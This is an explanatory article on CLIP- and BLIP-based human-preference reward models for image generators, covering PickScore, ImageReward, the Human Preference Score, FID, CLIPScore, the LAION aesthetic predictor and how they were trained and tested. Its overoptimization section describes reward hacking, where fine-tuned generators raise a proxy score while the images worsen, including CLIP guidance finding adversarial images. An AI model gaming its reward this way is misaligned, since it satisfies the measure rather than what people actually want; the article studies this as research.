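# Human-preference reward models built on CLIP for text-to-image generation

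## How a preference reward model scores an image

A text-to-image generator makes a picture from a written prompt. A preference reward model is a second, usually much smaller model that takes the prompt and the picture and returns a single number, which should be higher for pictures that people would choose. Researchers train it on preference pairs, each made up of two images for the same prompt and a label showing which one a person preferred. The best-known examples, PickScore, ImageReward and the Human Preference Score, all date from 2023. Researchers built them by fine-tuning CLIP or its relative BLIP, which already related images to text, so "CLIP-style scorer" is a convenient name for the whole group.

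### How a generator makes an image

Most of these generators are diffusion or flow models. To train a diffusion model, developers add varying amounts of random noise to real images and teach a network to predict the noise from the noisy image and its caption. To make a new image, the generator starts from pure noise and removes it gradually. Many generators, including Stable Diffusion, do this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

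A flow model does much the same with different bookkeeping. Its network predicts a velocity, meaning the direction and rate at which the noisy image should change. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) gives the update rule, in which time t runs from 1 (pure noise) down to 0 (a clean image):

x_next = x_now + (t_next − t_now) × velocity(x_now, t_now, prompt)

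The number of steps varies. FLUX Dev, a widely used flow model, takes 50 by default, according to *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026). The reward models discussed here were trained on finished images, so they score an image after the last step. Any method that trains a generator on that single score has to relate it to the steps that produced the image.

The prompt enters at every step, and in most systems a trick called classifier-free guidance strengthens its influence. The network runs twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and the generator exaggerates the difference:

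guided prediction = empty + w × (prompted − empty), with w greater than 1

A larger guidance scale w makes images match the prompt more closely but reduces their diversity somewhat, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Larger scales also tend to give more vivid images. People tend to like the results. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) logged the choices of people using a public image-generation app, who usually preferred images made at a scale of 9 to images from the same generator at a scale of 3.

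### CLIP and BLIP

CLIP has two encoders. One turns text into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns an image into a vector with the same number of entries. The model rescales both vectors to length 1, so their dot product (multiply matching entries and add the results) equals the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

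Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. They used batches of 32,768 pairs and compared every text in a batch with every image, which makes over a billion combinations. Training raised the cosine for the true pairs and lowered it for all the others, so that the model would match each image to its text and each text to its image. This task does not directly teach the model which of two images looks better when both fit the text, so preference training has to add that.

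A CLIP score is the cosine multiplied by a constant:

s = (text vector · image vector) × temperature

The temperature matters because it multiplies the cosines between texts and images, which sit in a narrow band. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured six generators with plain CLIP in *ImageReward*, and five averaged between 0.26 and 0.28. Without a large multiplier, differences that small would barely affect the training loss. Radford and colleagues made the multiplier a learned parameter, starting at about 14 and capped at 100 to keep training stable. For PickScore, Kirstain and colleagues kept the formula and retrained the network on human choices.

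The two encoders work separately, so the words of the prompt and the regions of the image interact only through the final dot product. This reduces the compute needed for scoring, because one text vector can be reused for any number of candidate images. It also means that the image encoder represents each image with the same vector for every prompt. If the prompt asks for a red mug on a blue table, the score can reflect which object has which colour only if the image vector contains that information.

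BLIP (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022), developed at Salesforce, can combine text and image earlier than CLIP does. Its image encoder cuts the picture into patches and produces a vector for each one. Its text encoder processes the prompt in a series of blocks, and in the mode relevant here, each block has an additional cross-attention layer, where each word's vector takes in a weighted mixture of the patch vectors. The patches most relevant to the word get the largest weights. By the last block, the text representation depends on the picture. BLIP's designers trained this mode to classify whether or not a text matches an image, and chose many mismatched pairs that closely resembled correct ones.

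ImageReward is built on BLIP, which combines the prompt and image through cross-attention. A small stack of ordinary layers then turns the joint representation into one number. Xu and colleagues chose BLIP because it predicted human preferences better than CLIP in their preliminary experiments. A drawback is that the text side must run again for every image.

The two designs score images on different scales, so a score of 0.2 from one scorer cannot be compared directly with a score of 28 from another. A cosine times 100 always falls between −100 and 100. ImageReward's final layers impose no such limit, and its average scores for the six generators on real users' prompts ranged from −1.24 to 0.26. Even within one scorer, the absolute value has no fixed meaning because of how training turns choices into numbers.

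### From choices to scores

People in these datasets pick between images. They do not hand out the scores that the model should learn. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption from 1952 that the chance of preferring one item over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A pulls ahead. Training then adjusts the scorer to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all preference pairs:

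loss = −log σ(s_preferred − s_rejected)

Suppose two images for the same prompt have cosines of 0.28 and 0.26. At a temperature of 100, their scores are 28 and 26. The difference is 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the scorer predicts that a person will choose the first image 88% of the time. If the person chose it, the loss is about 0.13 and training changes the model little. If they chose the other image, the loss is about 2.13 and the gradient on the scores is roughly seven times as large. At CLIP's starting temperature of about 14, the same cosines would give a prediction of only 57%.

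Kirstain and colleagues allowed ties and gave each image in a tied pair a target of 0.5, so the loss for that pair is lowest when the two scores are equal. For pairs with a clear winner, their formula reduces to the one above.

The loss depends only on score differences, so adding 5 to the score of every image for a given prompt does not change the loss. The Bradley–Terry model also places all images for a prompt on a single scale from worse to better, which hides disagreement between people. If 60% of people prefer a photograph and 40% prefer a drawing, the scores can differ only by about 0.4, the same small gap that would result if everyone were nearly indifferent. Preference accuracy, the usual test of a scorer, is cruder still because it measures only the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred image gets the higher score, regardless of the margin.

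A preference label does not record why someone chose an image. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang et al., 2026) points out that the two images in a pair often differ in style, visible flaws and faithfulness to the prompt at the same time. The paper splits a score into a part that depends on the image alone (its average over many prompts) and a remainder that depends on how well the image matches this particular prompt. Ordinary preference pairs reward either part, so a scorer can reach good accuracy by learning which images look attractive, without learning much about what they depict.

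### Three uses of the score

Researchers use these scorers to compare generators. They give each generator the same prompts, then either average the scores or count how often one generator's image outscores another's and turn the results into an Elo-style ranking. Random errors on single images largely cancel out over many prompts, but a consistent bias toward one style remains and favours whichever generator has that style.

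In best-of-n selection, the generator makes n images for a prompt and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues tried this with 100 images per prompt, and Xu and colleagues used 64. Selection doesn't change the generator's weights, so every selected image is one it could have made anyway, but each selected image takes n times as much computing.

Fine-tuning avoids that running cost by changing the generator itself. The standard objective, in the form that Su and colleagues give, is to maximise

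average score − β × KL(fine-tuned generator ‖ original generator)

The second term is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the fine-tuned generator's probability distribution has moved from the original's. The divergence is the average, over images from the fine-tuned generator, of the logarithm of each image's probability under that generator divided by its probability under the original. It is zero if nothing has changed, and the constant β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized.

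If training could reach the exact optimum, each image's original probability would be multiplied by e^(score/β), and the results would be rescaled to add up to one. With β at 1, a two-point lead multiplies an image's probability relative to its rival's by about seven. With β at 0.1, the factor is nearly 500 million, so the score almost entirely outweighs the original probabilities. The effect of a given β therefore depends on the scale of the scores. Actual training only approximates this optimum. Reward-gradient fine-tuning passes the derivative of the score back through the image into the generator's weights, while policy-gradient fine-tuning uses only the value of the score to make successful steps more likely.

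Best-of-n selection also has a KL divergence, even though no weights change, because keeping only the highest-scoring images shifts the output distribution. The standard formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 0.6 for the best of 4 and 3.6 for the best of 100. The divergence grows slowly, reaching only about 10 at n = 60,000.

### Overoptimization

All three uses treat the score as a stand-in for human judgement, and the last two try to raise it. Overoptimization, which many papers call reward hacking, means raising the score while the images get worse by human judgement. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking for images in nearly those words. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes the cause, which is that training exploits the weaknesses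 of an imperfect proxy. The general idea is known as Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

The classic measurements of reward model overoptimisation come from language models. Enough human labels would have been too expensive for Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* they used one large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised texts against the small models, and scored the results with the large one. As optimisation increased, the large model's score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-n selection, the large model's score followed the curve d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants fitted to each setting. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and further optimisation lowers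 the large model's score.

Random error in the scorer would only reduce the gain in true quality, so it does not explain the fall. If a score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same spread, selecting for a high score also selects for lucky noise, and only half of the apparent gain is real. True quality would still rise with the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to what they call extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes outputs outside the range the reward model was trained on, where the link between score and quality is weaker. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the model learns that longer is better without having seen any answers that are too long.

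Vividness could work the same way in images. People often prefer the more vivid of two ordinary pictures, so a scorer that rewards vividness predicts their choices well, including on held-out pairs, which come from the same sort of pictures. Fine-tuning then raises vividness for as long as doing so increases the score, which can produce garish images unlike any that annotators compared. The scorer's training data doesn't cover such images, so it extends the old pattern to them. High preference accuracy doesn't protect against this, because it is measured on ordinary pictures rather than on the images that fine-tuning will produce.

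Ba and colleagues give a small demonstration with plain CLIP as the reward. After 400 steps of fine-tuning, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, while scores from two preference models not used in the training had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. Neither of those two scores had moved at step 100. The pattern matches the definition, but this is indirect evidence because the scores came from models, not people.

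The KL penalty is meant to keep the generator near the images for which the scorer has evidence, and the generator can move further when there is more evidence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which again used text and a large model as judge, found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the KL divergence exceeds roughly that logarithm, increasing it further risks overoptimization. Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore extends the useful KL divergence by only about 2.3.

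The penalty may not add much to stopping early. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, true quality depended on how far the model had moved, not on whether a penalty had slowed it down, though they warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings. KL divergence is also an imprecise measure of distance because it includes changes in probability whether or not they affect quality. A small, targeted change can alter the outputs a great deal while barely increasing the KL divergence.

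## Automatic image scores before large preference datasets, 2021 to early 2023

Before 2023, researchers had no large public collection of people's choices between generated images, so they used scores developed for related problems. FID compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches a text, and the LAION aesthetic predictor estimates how much people would like an image, regardless of its prompt. None of these scores was trained on comparisons between images for the same prompt, which are the comparisons users of a generator make.

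### FID

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to evaluate generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator. To compute it, researchers pass both sets of images through Inception, a network that classifies photographs, and take a vector for each image from one of its last layers. They then calculate the mean m and the covariance matrix C of the vectors in each set:

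FID = ‖m_gen − m_real‖² + Tr(C_gen + C_real − 2(C_gen C_real)^½)

The first term is the squared distance between the two means, and the second compares how the vectors spread around them. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better, and two sets with the same mean and covariance have an FID of zero.

To check FID, Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs of celebrities with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and FID rose steadily with the damage. That is a reasonable test for a measure of realism, but it doesn't involve choosing between two undamaged pictures. FID also ignores the prompt, so shuffling a generator's images among the prompts wouldn't change its score. And because FID describes a whole set of images, it can't be used to pick the best of several candidates.

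### CLIPScore

CLIPScore does use the text. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, defined it from the cosine between CLIP's text and image vectors:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine, 0)

The observed cosines ranged from roughly 0 to 0.4, so the multiplier only stretches them to a range from 0 to 1. None were negative, so in practice CLIPScore ranks images exactly as the plain cosine does.

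Hessel and colleagues designed the score to judge captions of photographs. In one test on pairs of captions that differed in a single noun phrase, such as "motorcycle" in place of "bicycle", the correct caption got the higher score 87.2% of the time. Researchers working on image generation instead used the score to compare images for the same text. This is harder for CLIP, because many candidate images contain the right objects and differ mainly in how well the generator drew them.

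*GLIDE* (2021) compared classifier-free guidance with CLIP guidance, two ways of steering a diffusion model towards its prompt. CLIP guidance adjusts the image during generation to increase its CLIP score. It raised that score much further, but human judges preferred the images from classifier-free guidance, with Elo ratings of 82.7 against −73.2 for realism and 110.9 against 29.3 for matching the prompt. *GLIDE* hypothesized that CLIP guidance had found adversarial examples, images that score well by exploiting quirks of CLIP. This was a case of overoptimization, more than a year before anyone released a CLIP-style scorer trained on preferences.

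### The LAION aesthetic predictor

CLIP's image vectors also carry information about how attractive a picture is. In December 2021 a programmer posting as RiversHaveWings (2021) fitted a linear regression to predict average ratings from CLIP vectors, using AVA, a collection of about 250,000 photographs from an online competition site. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the DALL-E 2 paper, used a similar linear model, which predicted human judgements of realism, to choose its sampling settings.

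The version that became widely used came from LAION, a non-profit organisation that publishes open datasets. LAION trained the first predictor on only 5,000 rated AI-generated images, according to *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022). For the second, it added more such images, a set of rated logos, and AVA. All the ratings ran from 1 to 10. The network contains only linear layers, so its output is a weighted sum of the entries in the image vector plus a constant. Other designs predicted the ratings slightly more accurately, but Schuhmann preferred this one's rankings when he inspected the results.

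LAION used the predictor mainly as a filter, scoring 2.37 billion images with English captions and publishing subsets by minimum score: 600 million images at 5 or higher (about a quarter of the total), 12 million at 6 or higher, and 625,000 at 6.5 or higher. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the first version of Stable Diffusion trained on LAION images without this filter. Later versions continued training on the subset at 5 or higher, with further filters for size and watermarks. Stable Diffusion's training data therefore reflected a learned aesthetic preference before anyone fine-tuned the model on human choices.

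Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) found in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that about 60% of the predictor's training images were AVA photographs. AI enthusiasts rated the rest, and 50 of them supplied 87.4% of the ratings for the AI-generated images. AVA voters judged each photograph against the theme of a contest, so the ratings didn't all measure the same thing. Photographs in contests on themes such as fear tended to get lower scores, but the predictor was trained on the average scores without accounting for theme.

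Taylor and colleagues then scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached 6.5, and none of those came from the museum's African, Oceanic, Islamic, Egyptian or Greek and Roman collections. Stable Diffusion's lower threshold of 5 would still have excluded more than half of the Islamic art (median 4.56) while keeping most of the European paintings (median 5.73). In a second art collection, 208 of 214 street scenes and other works by Edouard Cortès reached 6.5, compared with one of 762 works by Picasso. Flat photographs of pots and armour may score poorly for reasons unrelated to culture, as Taylor and colleagues partly concede. The predictor was still widely used in January 2026, and LAION had not released a successor.

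### How the scores compared with human judgement

Evidence against all three accumulated in 2023. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 papers and found that many relied entirely on automatic measures such as FID. In its pilot study, these measures did not agree with people's judgements.

Kirstain and colleagues asked people to rank images generated from 100 captions in MS-COCO, a standard dataset of everyday photographs. The nine generators were three models, each run at guidance scales of 3, 6 and 9. The win rates implied by FID correlated at −0.900 with the human ones, so FID ranked the generators in nearly the reverse of the human order. The fact that FID ignores prompts might explain a lack of correlation, but the choice of generators probably explains the negative one. Kirstain and colleagues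 suggest that the vivid images people like at higher guidance scales look less like the MS-COCO photographs, which makes FID worse.

A milder result from Xu and colleagues fits that explanation. They compared six models, each at the guidance scale that gave its best FID, and found a rank correlation of 0.09 between FID and human judgement. FID was therefore close to useless for ranking these models, though it did not reverse their order. The two rankings were based on different images, because people judged images generated from real users' prompts while FID used MS-COCO.

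FID also depends on the choice of reference images. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 with between 15 and 50 denoising steps. More steps generally improved the images. FID improved too when the reference set contained only faces, but it got worse when the reference set was MS-COCO. They measured quality with ImageReward rather than human judges, so this is weaker evidence than a user study. *CADMA* (November 2026) still describes FID as the dominant measure for comparing whole sets of images.

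CLIPScore and the aesthetic predictor can score single images, so researchers could test them directly against people's choices. *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) counted how often each score was highest for the image a user had picked from a group of up to four. Two other tests used pairs of images.

| Percentage correct | Groups of up to four (Wu and colleagues) | Pairs (Xu and colleagues) | Pairs with ties (Kirstain and colleagues) |
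|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 26.1 | 50 | 56.8 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 31.4 | 57.4 | 56.8 |
| CLIP score | 32.9 | 54.8 | 60.8 |

The columns cannot be compared because the tasks differ and the third test gives half a point when only the label or only the prediction is a tie. Within each column, both scores are at most a few points better than guessing. Which score is better depends on the test. That makes sense if people care about both how an image looks and how well it matches the prompt, and the balance varies with the prompts and the annotators.

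### Learning from good and bad labels

In February 2023, Lee, Liu and colleagues published *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, which started with how well images matched their prompts. They built about 2,700 simple prompts from lists of objects, colours, numbers and backgrounds ("two green dogs in a city"), generated 27,528 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and asked people to mark each image as good or bad. People marked only 34% of the images for counting prompts as good, compared with 70% for colour prompts.

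Their reward model was a small network that took CLIP's text and image vectors and predicted the label. They also generated altered versions of each good image's prompt, such as "green dog" in place of "red dog", and trained the model to score the original prompt highest. On prompts with new objects, the model agreed with human preferences about 80% of the time. That is much higher than the figures in the table, but these prompts have fairly clear right answers.

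Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on its own images, weighting each image's loss by the predicted reward. To keep the results natural, they added LAION images that the aesthetic predictor had scored at 6.5 or higher. Nine people judged each comparison between the fine-tuned and original generators. In half of the comparisons, at least seven of the nine preferred the fine-tuned generator for matching the prompt. The original did slightly better on image quality, where at least seven people preferred it in 15% of comparisons and the fine-tuned generator in 10%.

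When Lee and colleagues instead generated 16 images with the original model and kept the four with the highest reward, prompt match improved almost as much as with fine-tuning, and quality did not suffer. In a direct comparison, the fine-tuned generator did somewhat better on prompt match (20% against 10%) but clearly worse on quality (3% against 20%). Some of its images were oversaturated or contained duplicated objects, and its results were less varied for some prompts. Lee and colleagues suspected that raters had given good marks to similarly saturated images because the instructions concerned the prompt and not the colours.

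### Human Preference Score v1

In March 2023 Wu and colleagues took their labels from ordinary use instead. On the Stable Diffusion community's Discord server, users typed a prompt to a bot, received several images, and sent one back for refinement. Wu and colleagues downloaded the chat history and treated the returned image as the preferred one. This gave them 25,205 choices by 2,659 users among 98,807 images, mostly in groups of four. The method needed no rating guidelines, and the users making the choices knew what their prompts were meant to produce.

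The Human Preference Score (HPS) is the cosine between a prompt and an image, multiplied by 100, as computed by a CLIP model whose later layers in both encoders were fine-tuned on 20,205 of the choices. Training raised the cosine between the prompt and the chosen image and lowered it for the others. On the 5,000 remaining choices, HPS identified the user's pick 43.5% of the time, compared with 32.9% for the original CLIP and 42.0% for human participants. These results suggest that much of what drives an individual choice cannot be recovered from the prompt and the images. They don't show that HPS judges images better than people do, because the participants were guessing at a stranger's taste.

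HPS also predicted preferences for images from a generator absent from its training data. On 398 pairs that set a DALL·E image against a Stable Diffusion one, it matched people's choices 61.5% of the time, compared with 56.8% for CLIP. This was close to the 63.5% rate at which people agreed with each other. However, Wu and colleagues noticed that HPS put more weight than CLIP on how an image looked and less on whether its contents matched the prompt.

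They then used HPS to adapt Stable Diffusion 1.4, without passing any gradient from the scorer to the generator. The procedure had four steps:

1. They scored images from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts and Stable Diffusion outputs, and compared the images that shared a prompt.
2. They kept an image as preferred if HPS put it clearly ahead of the rest. In a group of four, its predicted chance of being chosen had to exceed 50%. The same rule with the scores reversed selected the clearly bad images. This left 37,572 preferred and 21,108 non-preferred images.
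3. They added the words "Weird image." to the front of each bad image's prompt and trained a LoRA, a small set of additional weights, on both groups. They also included about 200,000 real images from LAION's subset at 6.5 or higher.
4. When generating, they used "Weird image." in place of the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance. The generator then exaggerated the difference between what the user had asked for and what it had learned to call weird.

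In the human evaluation, five people compared 100 pairs of images from the original and adapted models, each pair made with the same prompt and starting noise, and chose the image in each pair that better satisfied the prompt writer's intention. The adapted model won the majority vote on 72% of the prompts and the original on 28%. The gain was largest where the original image had obvious flaws such as misshapen limbs, and images that were already good barely improved.

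The vote does not isolate the effect of HPS, because the adapted model had also trained on 200,000 attractive real images, which could have helped by themselves. Wu and colleagues trained a version on those images alone and show examples where it still draws unnatural limbs, but they didn't include that version in a vote.

They also cautioned that the choices came from a small, self-selected group of Discord users, many of them practised at writing prompts for Stable Diffusion. Some of what HPS learned still applied outside that group. On the Pick-a-Pic test (last column of the table), which users of a different app labelled, HPS reached 66.7%, about six points above plain CLIP.

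## ImageReward and PickScore, spring 2023

The first Human Preference Score was trained on about 25,000 choices from a chat log. Two other teams collected far more data that spring. In April 2023, Xu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI introduced ImageReward, which they trained on rankings by paid annotators. Kirstain and colleagues at Tel Aviv University and Stability AI trained PickScore on choices by users of an image-generation app. The annotators followed written guidelines and judged images for other people's prompts, while the app's users judged images generated from their own prompts and could choose for any reason.

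### ImageReward's annotators

Xu and colleagues took their prompts from the 1.8 million in DiffusionDB. Many of these are near-duplicates, so the team used a language model to turn each prompt into a vector and linked it to its 150 nearest neighbours. An algorithm then picked prompts one at a time, scoring each based on how many of its neighbours had not yet been picked. This produced 10,000 prompts spread across topics, each with 4 to 9 existing images.

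A professional annotation company supplied the annotators. Candidates studied the guidelines and took a test, and the team rejected those whose answers agreed too little with the researchers' and with those of the majority of annotators. Inspectors checked every annotation and reassigned invalid ones to another annotator. After two months the team had valid annotations for 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 pairs.

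Annotators worked through each prompt in three steps:

1. They assigned the prompt to a category, such as people or food, and flagged problems such as an unclear request or violent content.
2. They rated each image from 1 to 7 on overall quality, match with the prompt ("alignment") and fidelity. They also ticked boxes for specific faults, including deformed bodies, blur and sexual content.
3. They ranked the images by dragging them into five slots from best to worst, with at most two images in a slot. The software rejected any ranking that contradicted the ratings.

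Fidelity meant that things should have the correct shape and features, so a unicorn with two horns would lose points. The third criterion, harmlessness, covered images that were violent, pornographic or prejudiced, or that caused psychological discomfort.

When these criteria conflicted, the guidelines usually gave fidelity and harmlessness priority over alignment, so an image that closely followed a violent prompt could lose to a milder image that followed it less closely. But an image that matched the prompt much better could still win if it was only slightly worse in fidelity and harmlessness. ImageReward's labels record what people preferred under these rules, which may differ from what the same people would have chosen for themselves.

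The ratings also show what generators got wrong at the time. On average across the prompt categories, annotators found deformed or incoherent bodies in 21% of images and unrealistic repetition, such as a second body attached to the first, in 3%. Images generally got higher ratings when more of the prompt consisted of phrases such as "8k" and "highly detailed".

Xu and colleagues later released the data on Hugging Face as *ImageRewardDB*, which lists each image's rank and three ratings. For example, one digital painting of a holy woman ranked fifth out of nine, with 4 for overall quality, 3 for alignment and 4 for fidelity. ImageReward learned only from the rankings, so it gives each image one score, not three.

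### Training ImageReward

Xu and colleagues added a small scoring network to BLIP and trained the combined model with the Bradley–Terry loss on every untied pair of images in a ranking. Nine images make 36 pairs, but ranking them in five slots produces at least four ties, so a prompt could supply at most 32 training pairs.

The model quickly overfitted, learning details of the training pairs that did not help with new ones. To limit this, Xu and colleagues froze some of BLIP's transformer layers and trained only the rest. They tried different proportions of frozen layers, learning rates and batch sizes, and got the best accuracy with 70% of the layers frozen. Freezing helps because a large network can easily memorise labels for 8,000 prompts, while BLIP's original weights already contain general knowledge about images and text.

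Xu and colleagues also trained a version on CLIP, adding a similar small network to it. With about 8,000 training prompts, the BLIP version reached a preference accuracy of 65.14% and the CLIP version 62.98%. BLIP had already reached 63.07% with only 1,000 prompts, and it was more accurate than CLIP even without any preference training (57.76% against 54.82%). BLIP's cross-attention is one possible reason, but the two models also differ in their original training data, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the way BLIP's designers cleaned up their captions may explain part of the gap. The experiment can't separate the effects of cross-attention and training data.

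More data helped both versions, though not by much. Going from 4,000 to 8,000 prompts added 0.4 points for BLIP and 1.1 for CLIP.

Xu and colleagues measured accuracy on 6,399 pairs from 466 test prompts, which they chose from annotators who agreed more with the researchers. That probably made the test labels more consistent than the training labels and closer to the researchers' judgements, so 65.14% could overstate how well ImageReward predicts annotators in general. A separate check suggests the effect was small. On 778 pairs from 40 other prompts, ImageReward agreed with individual annotators 65.3% of the time and with researchers 64.5%. Annotators also agreed with one another 65.3% of the time, so the model predicted an annotator's choice about as well as a second annotator did.

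Some of the disagreement was noise, since the majority choice of several annotators agreed with a researcher 73.4% of the time, compared with 65.3% for a single annotator. Only one person annotated each prompt in the main dataset, which Xu and colleagues list as a limitation.

In *PAL*, Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) object to choosing annotators by their agreement with researchers. Doing so removes people whose tastes differ, so the dataset shows less disagreement than the public would. Both checks on ImageReward's accuracy have this problem, because every annotator had already passed the agreement test.

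### Pick-a-Pic's users

In the Pick-a-Pic app, a user typed a prompt, got two images, and picked one or declared a tie. After a pick, the app replaced the rejected image with a new one, and this continued until the user changed the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues had also piloted four images at a time and pairs without a tie option, but pairs with a tie option held users' interest best and gave the highest agreement between raters.

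Because the winner stayed on the screen, one good image could appear in many successive pairs. Consistent with this, the training set of the larger second version of the dataset has 959,040 pairs but only 1,029,802 distinct combinations of prompt and image, or about one new image per pair, according to *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025). The dataset therefore contains less independent information than the number of pairs suggests.

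The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, versions of Stable Diffusion XL, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, at various guidance scales. Kirstain and colleagues found users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit and required a Gmail or Discord login. They banned people who made sexual or otherwise unsuitable images, ran several copies of the app at once, or judged images implausibly fast. They also capped each user at 1,000 interactions, a limit they occasionally raised.

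PickScore's training set contains 583,747 examples from 4,375 users and 37,523 prompts, or about 133 examples per user and 16 per prompt. For the test set, Kirstain and colleagues took 500 prompts, each by a different user, and kept one example per prompt so that no single user could dominate the result. None of those prompts appears in the training set.

The two teams disagreed about whose judgements to trust. Kirstain and colleagues argued that paid workers have no personal interest in the images and don't know what the writer of the prompt had in mind. Xu and colleagues replied, in effect, that choices collected from users online are noisy and follow no common standard. Both objections have some merit. Guidelines make labels more consistent, but they also put the researchers' priorities into the data. Pick-a-Pic avoids that, but it includes some careless choices, as Kirstain and colleagues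 acknowledge. Its users were also people who responded to social media posts, so their tastes may not be typical.

Pick-a-Pic became a standard training set for generators as well as scorers. *FestDPO*, a September 2026 paper on fine-tuning fast generators, still used the second version, with 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts. This is about 11% fewer pairs than in the full training set, which is close to the usual share of ties.

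### Training PickScore

PickScore's loss compares the user's choice, which may be a tie, with the model's prediction:

loss = p₁(log p₁ − log q₁) + p₂(log p₂ − log q₂)

The pair [p₁, p₂] is [1, 0] if the user picked the first image, [0, 1] if they picked the second and [0.5, 0.5] for a tie. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the two scores into the predicted probabilities q₁ and q₂. The whole expression is the KL divergence between p and q, where any term with p equal to 0 counts as 0.

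This is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss when the user makes a clear choice. If the user declares a tie between images whose scores differ by 2 points, the loss is 0.43. Ties make up about 12% of the training set. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) counts 71,907 of them.

Some users made dozens of comparisons for one prompt, so the model could have overfit to a few prompts. Kirstain and colleagues therefore weighted each example in inverse proportion to the number of examples with the same prompt, which gave every prompt the same total weight.

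Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP-H, an open version of CLIP with about a billion parameters, for 4,000 steps of 128 examples each. That is 512,000 examples, less than one pass through the training set. The run took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs. They didn't search for better training settings, but they did try a loss closer to CLIP's original one, which also compared each chosen image with the images for other prompts in the batch. Accuracy fell from 70.5% with the simpler loss to 65.2%.

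Much of what PickScore learned may already have been in CLIP's vectors. Chen and colleagues left CLIP-H unchanged and trained only a small two-layer network on its outputs, which required just one consumer graphics card. On the Pick-a-Pic test set, the network scored 71.1%, compared with 71.9% for PickScore and 59.2% for plain CLIP-H.

### What "superhuman" means

PickScore's accuracy of 70.5% comes from a measure that allows for ties. A scorer earns one point for matching the user's label, half a point if only the label or only the prediction is a tie, and nothing otherwise. A prediction counts as a tie if the two predicted probabilities differ by less than a threshold. Kirstain and colleagues chose the threshold for each scorer that worked best on the validation set.

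The random baseline is 56.8% rather than 50% because calling every pair a tie earns a full point for each real tie and half a point for every other pair. If 12.3% of pairs are ties, as in the training set, that strategy scores 56.2%. The aesthetic predictor also scored 56.8%, as it would if its best threshold turned every prediction into a tie.

PickScore scored 70.5%, compared with 68.0% for human experts, and Kirstain and colleagues called its performance superhuman. The experts, who were the researchers' friends and colleagues, saw the prompt and two images but didn't know the user's idea or reasons for wanting the picture. The correct answer was whatever the user had chosen. PickScore therefore predicted the user's preference better than outsiders did, but that doesn't mean it judges images better than the person who wrote the prompt. Participants in the test of the first Human Preference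 Score also had to guess someone else's preference.

Even in this narrow sense, the lead is only 2.5 points, or about 12 of the 500 test examples, and could be due to chance. The experts also decided when to call a tie, while the scorers used tie thresholds tuned to the measure. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Pick-a-Pic (v1)* gives PickScore's accuracy as 70.2%, below the paper's 70.5% average over three training runs.

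The test set of Pick-a-Pic's second version can overstate PickScore's accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that 58% of the clear choices in it also appear in the first version's training or validation data. PickScore was right on 74.2% of these overlapping pairs and 68.0% of the others. Anyone testing PickScore on this set needs to remove the overlap first.

Some of the remaining errors come from differences in personal taste, which a single score cannot represent. In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 631 frequent Pick-a-Pic users. Their model gives each image 50 scores, based on attributes such as art style, colour palette and mood, and takes their weighted sum. It predicted about 69.5% of held-out choices when all users shared the same weights, and about 77% when each user had separate weights. The gain was between 5.5 and 7.9 points in every group, including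 users with only 11 to 20 pairs to learn from.

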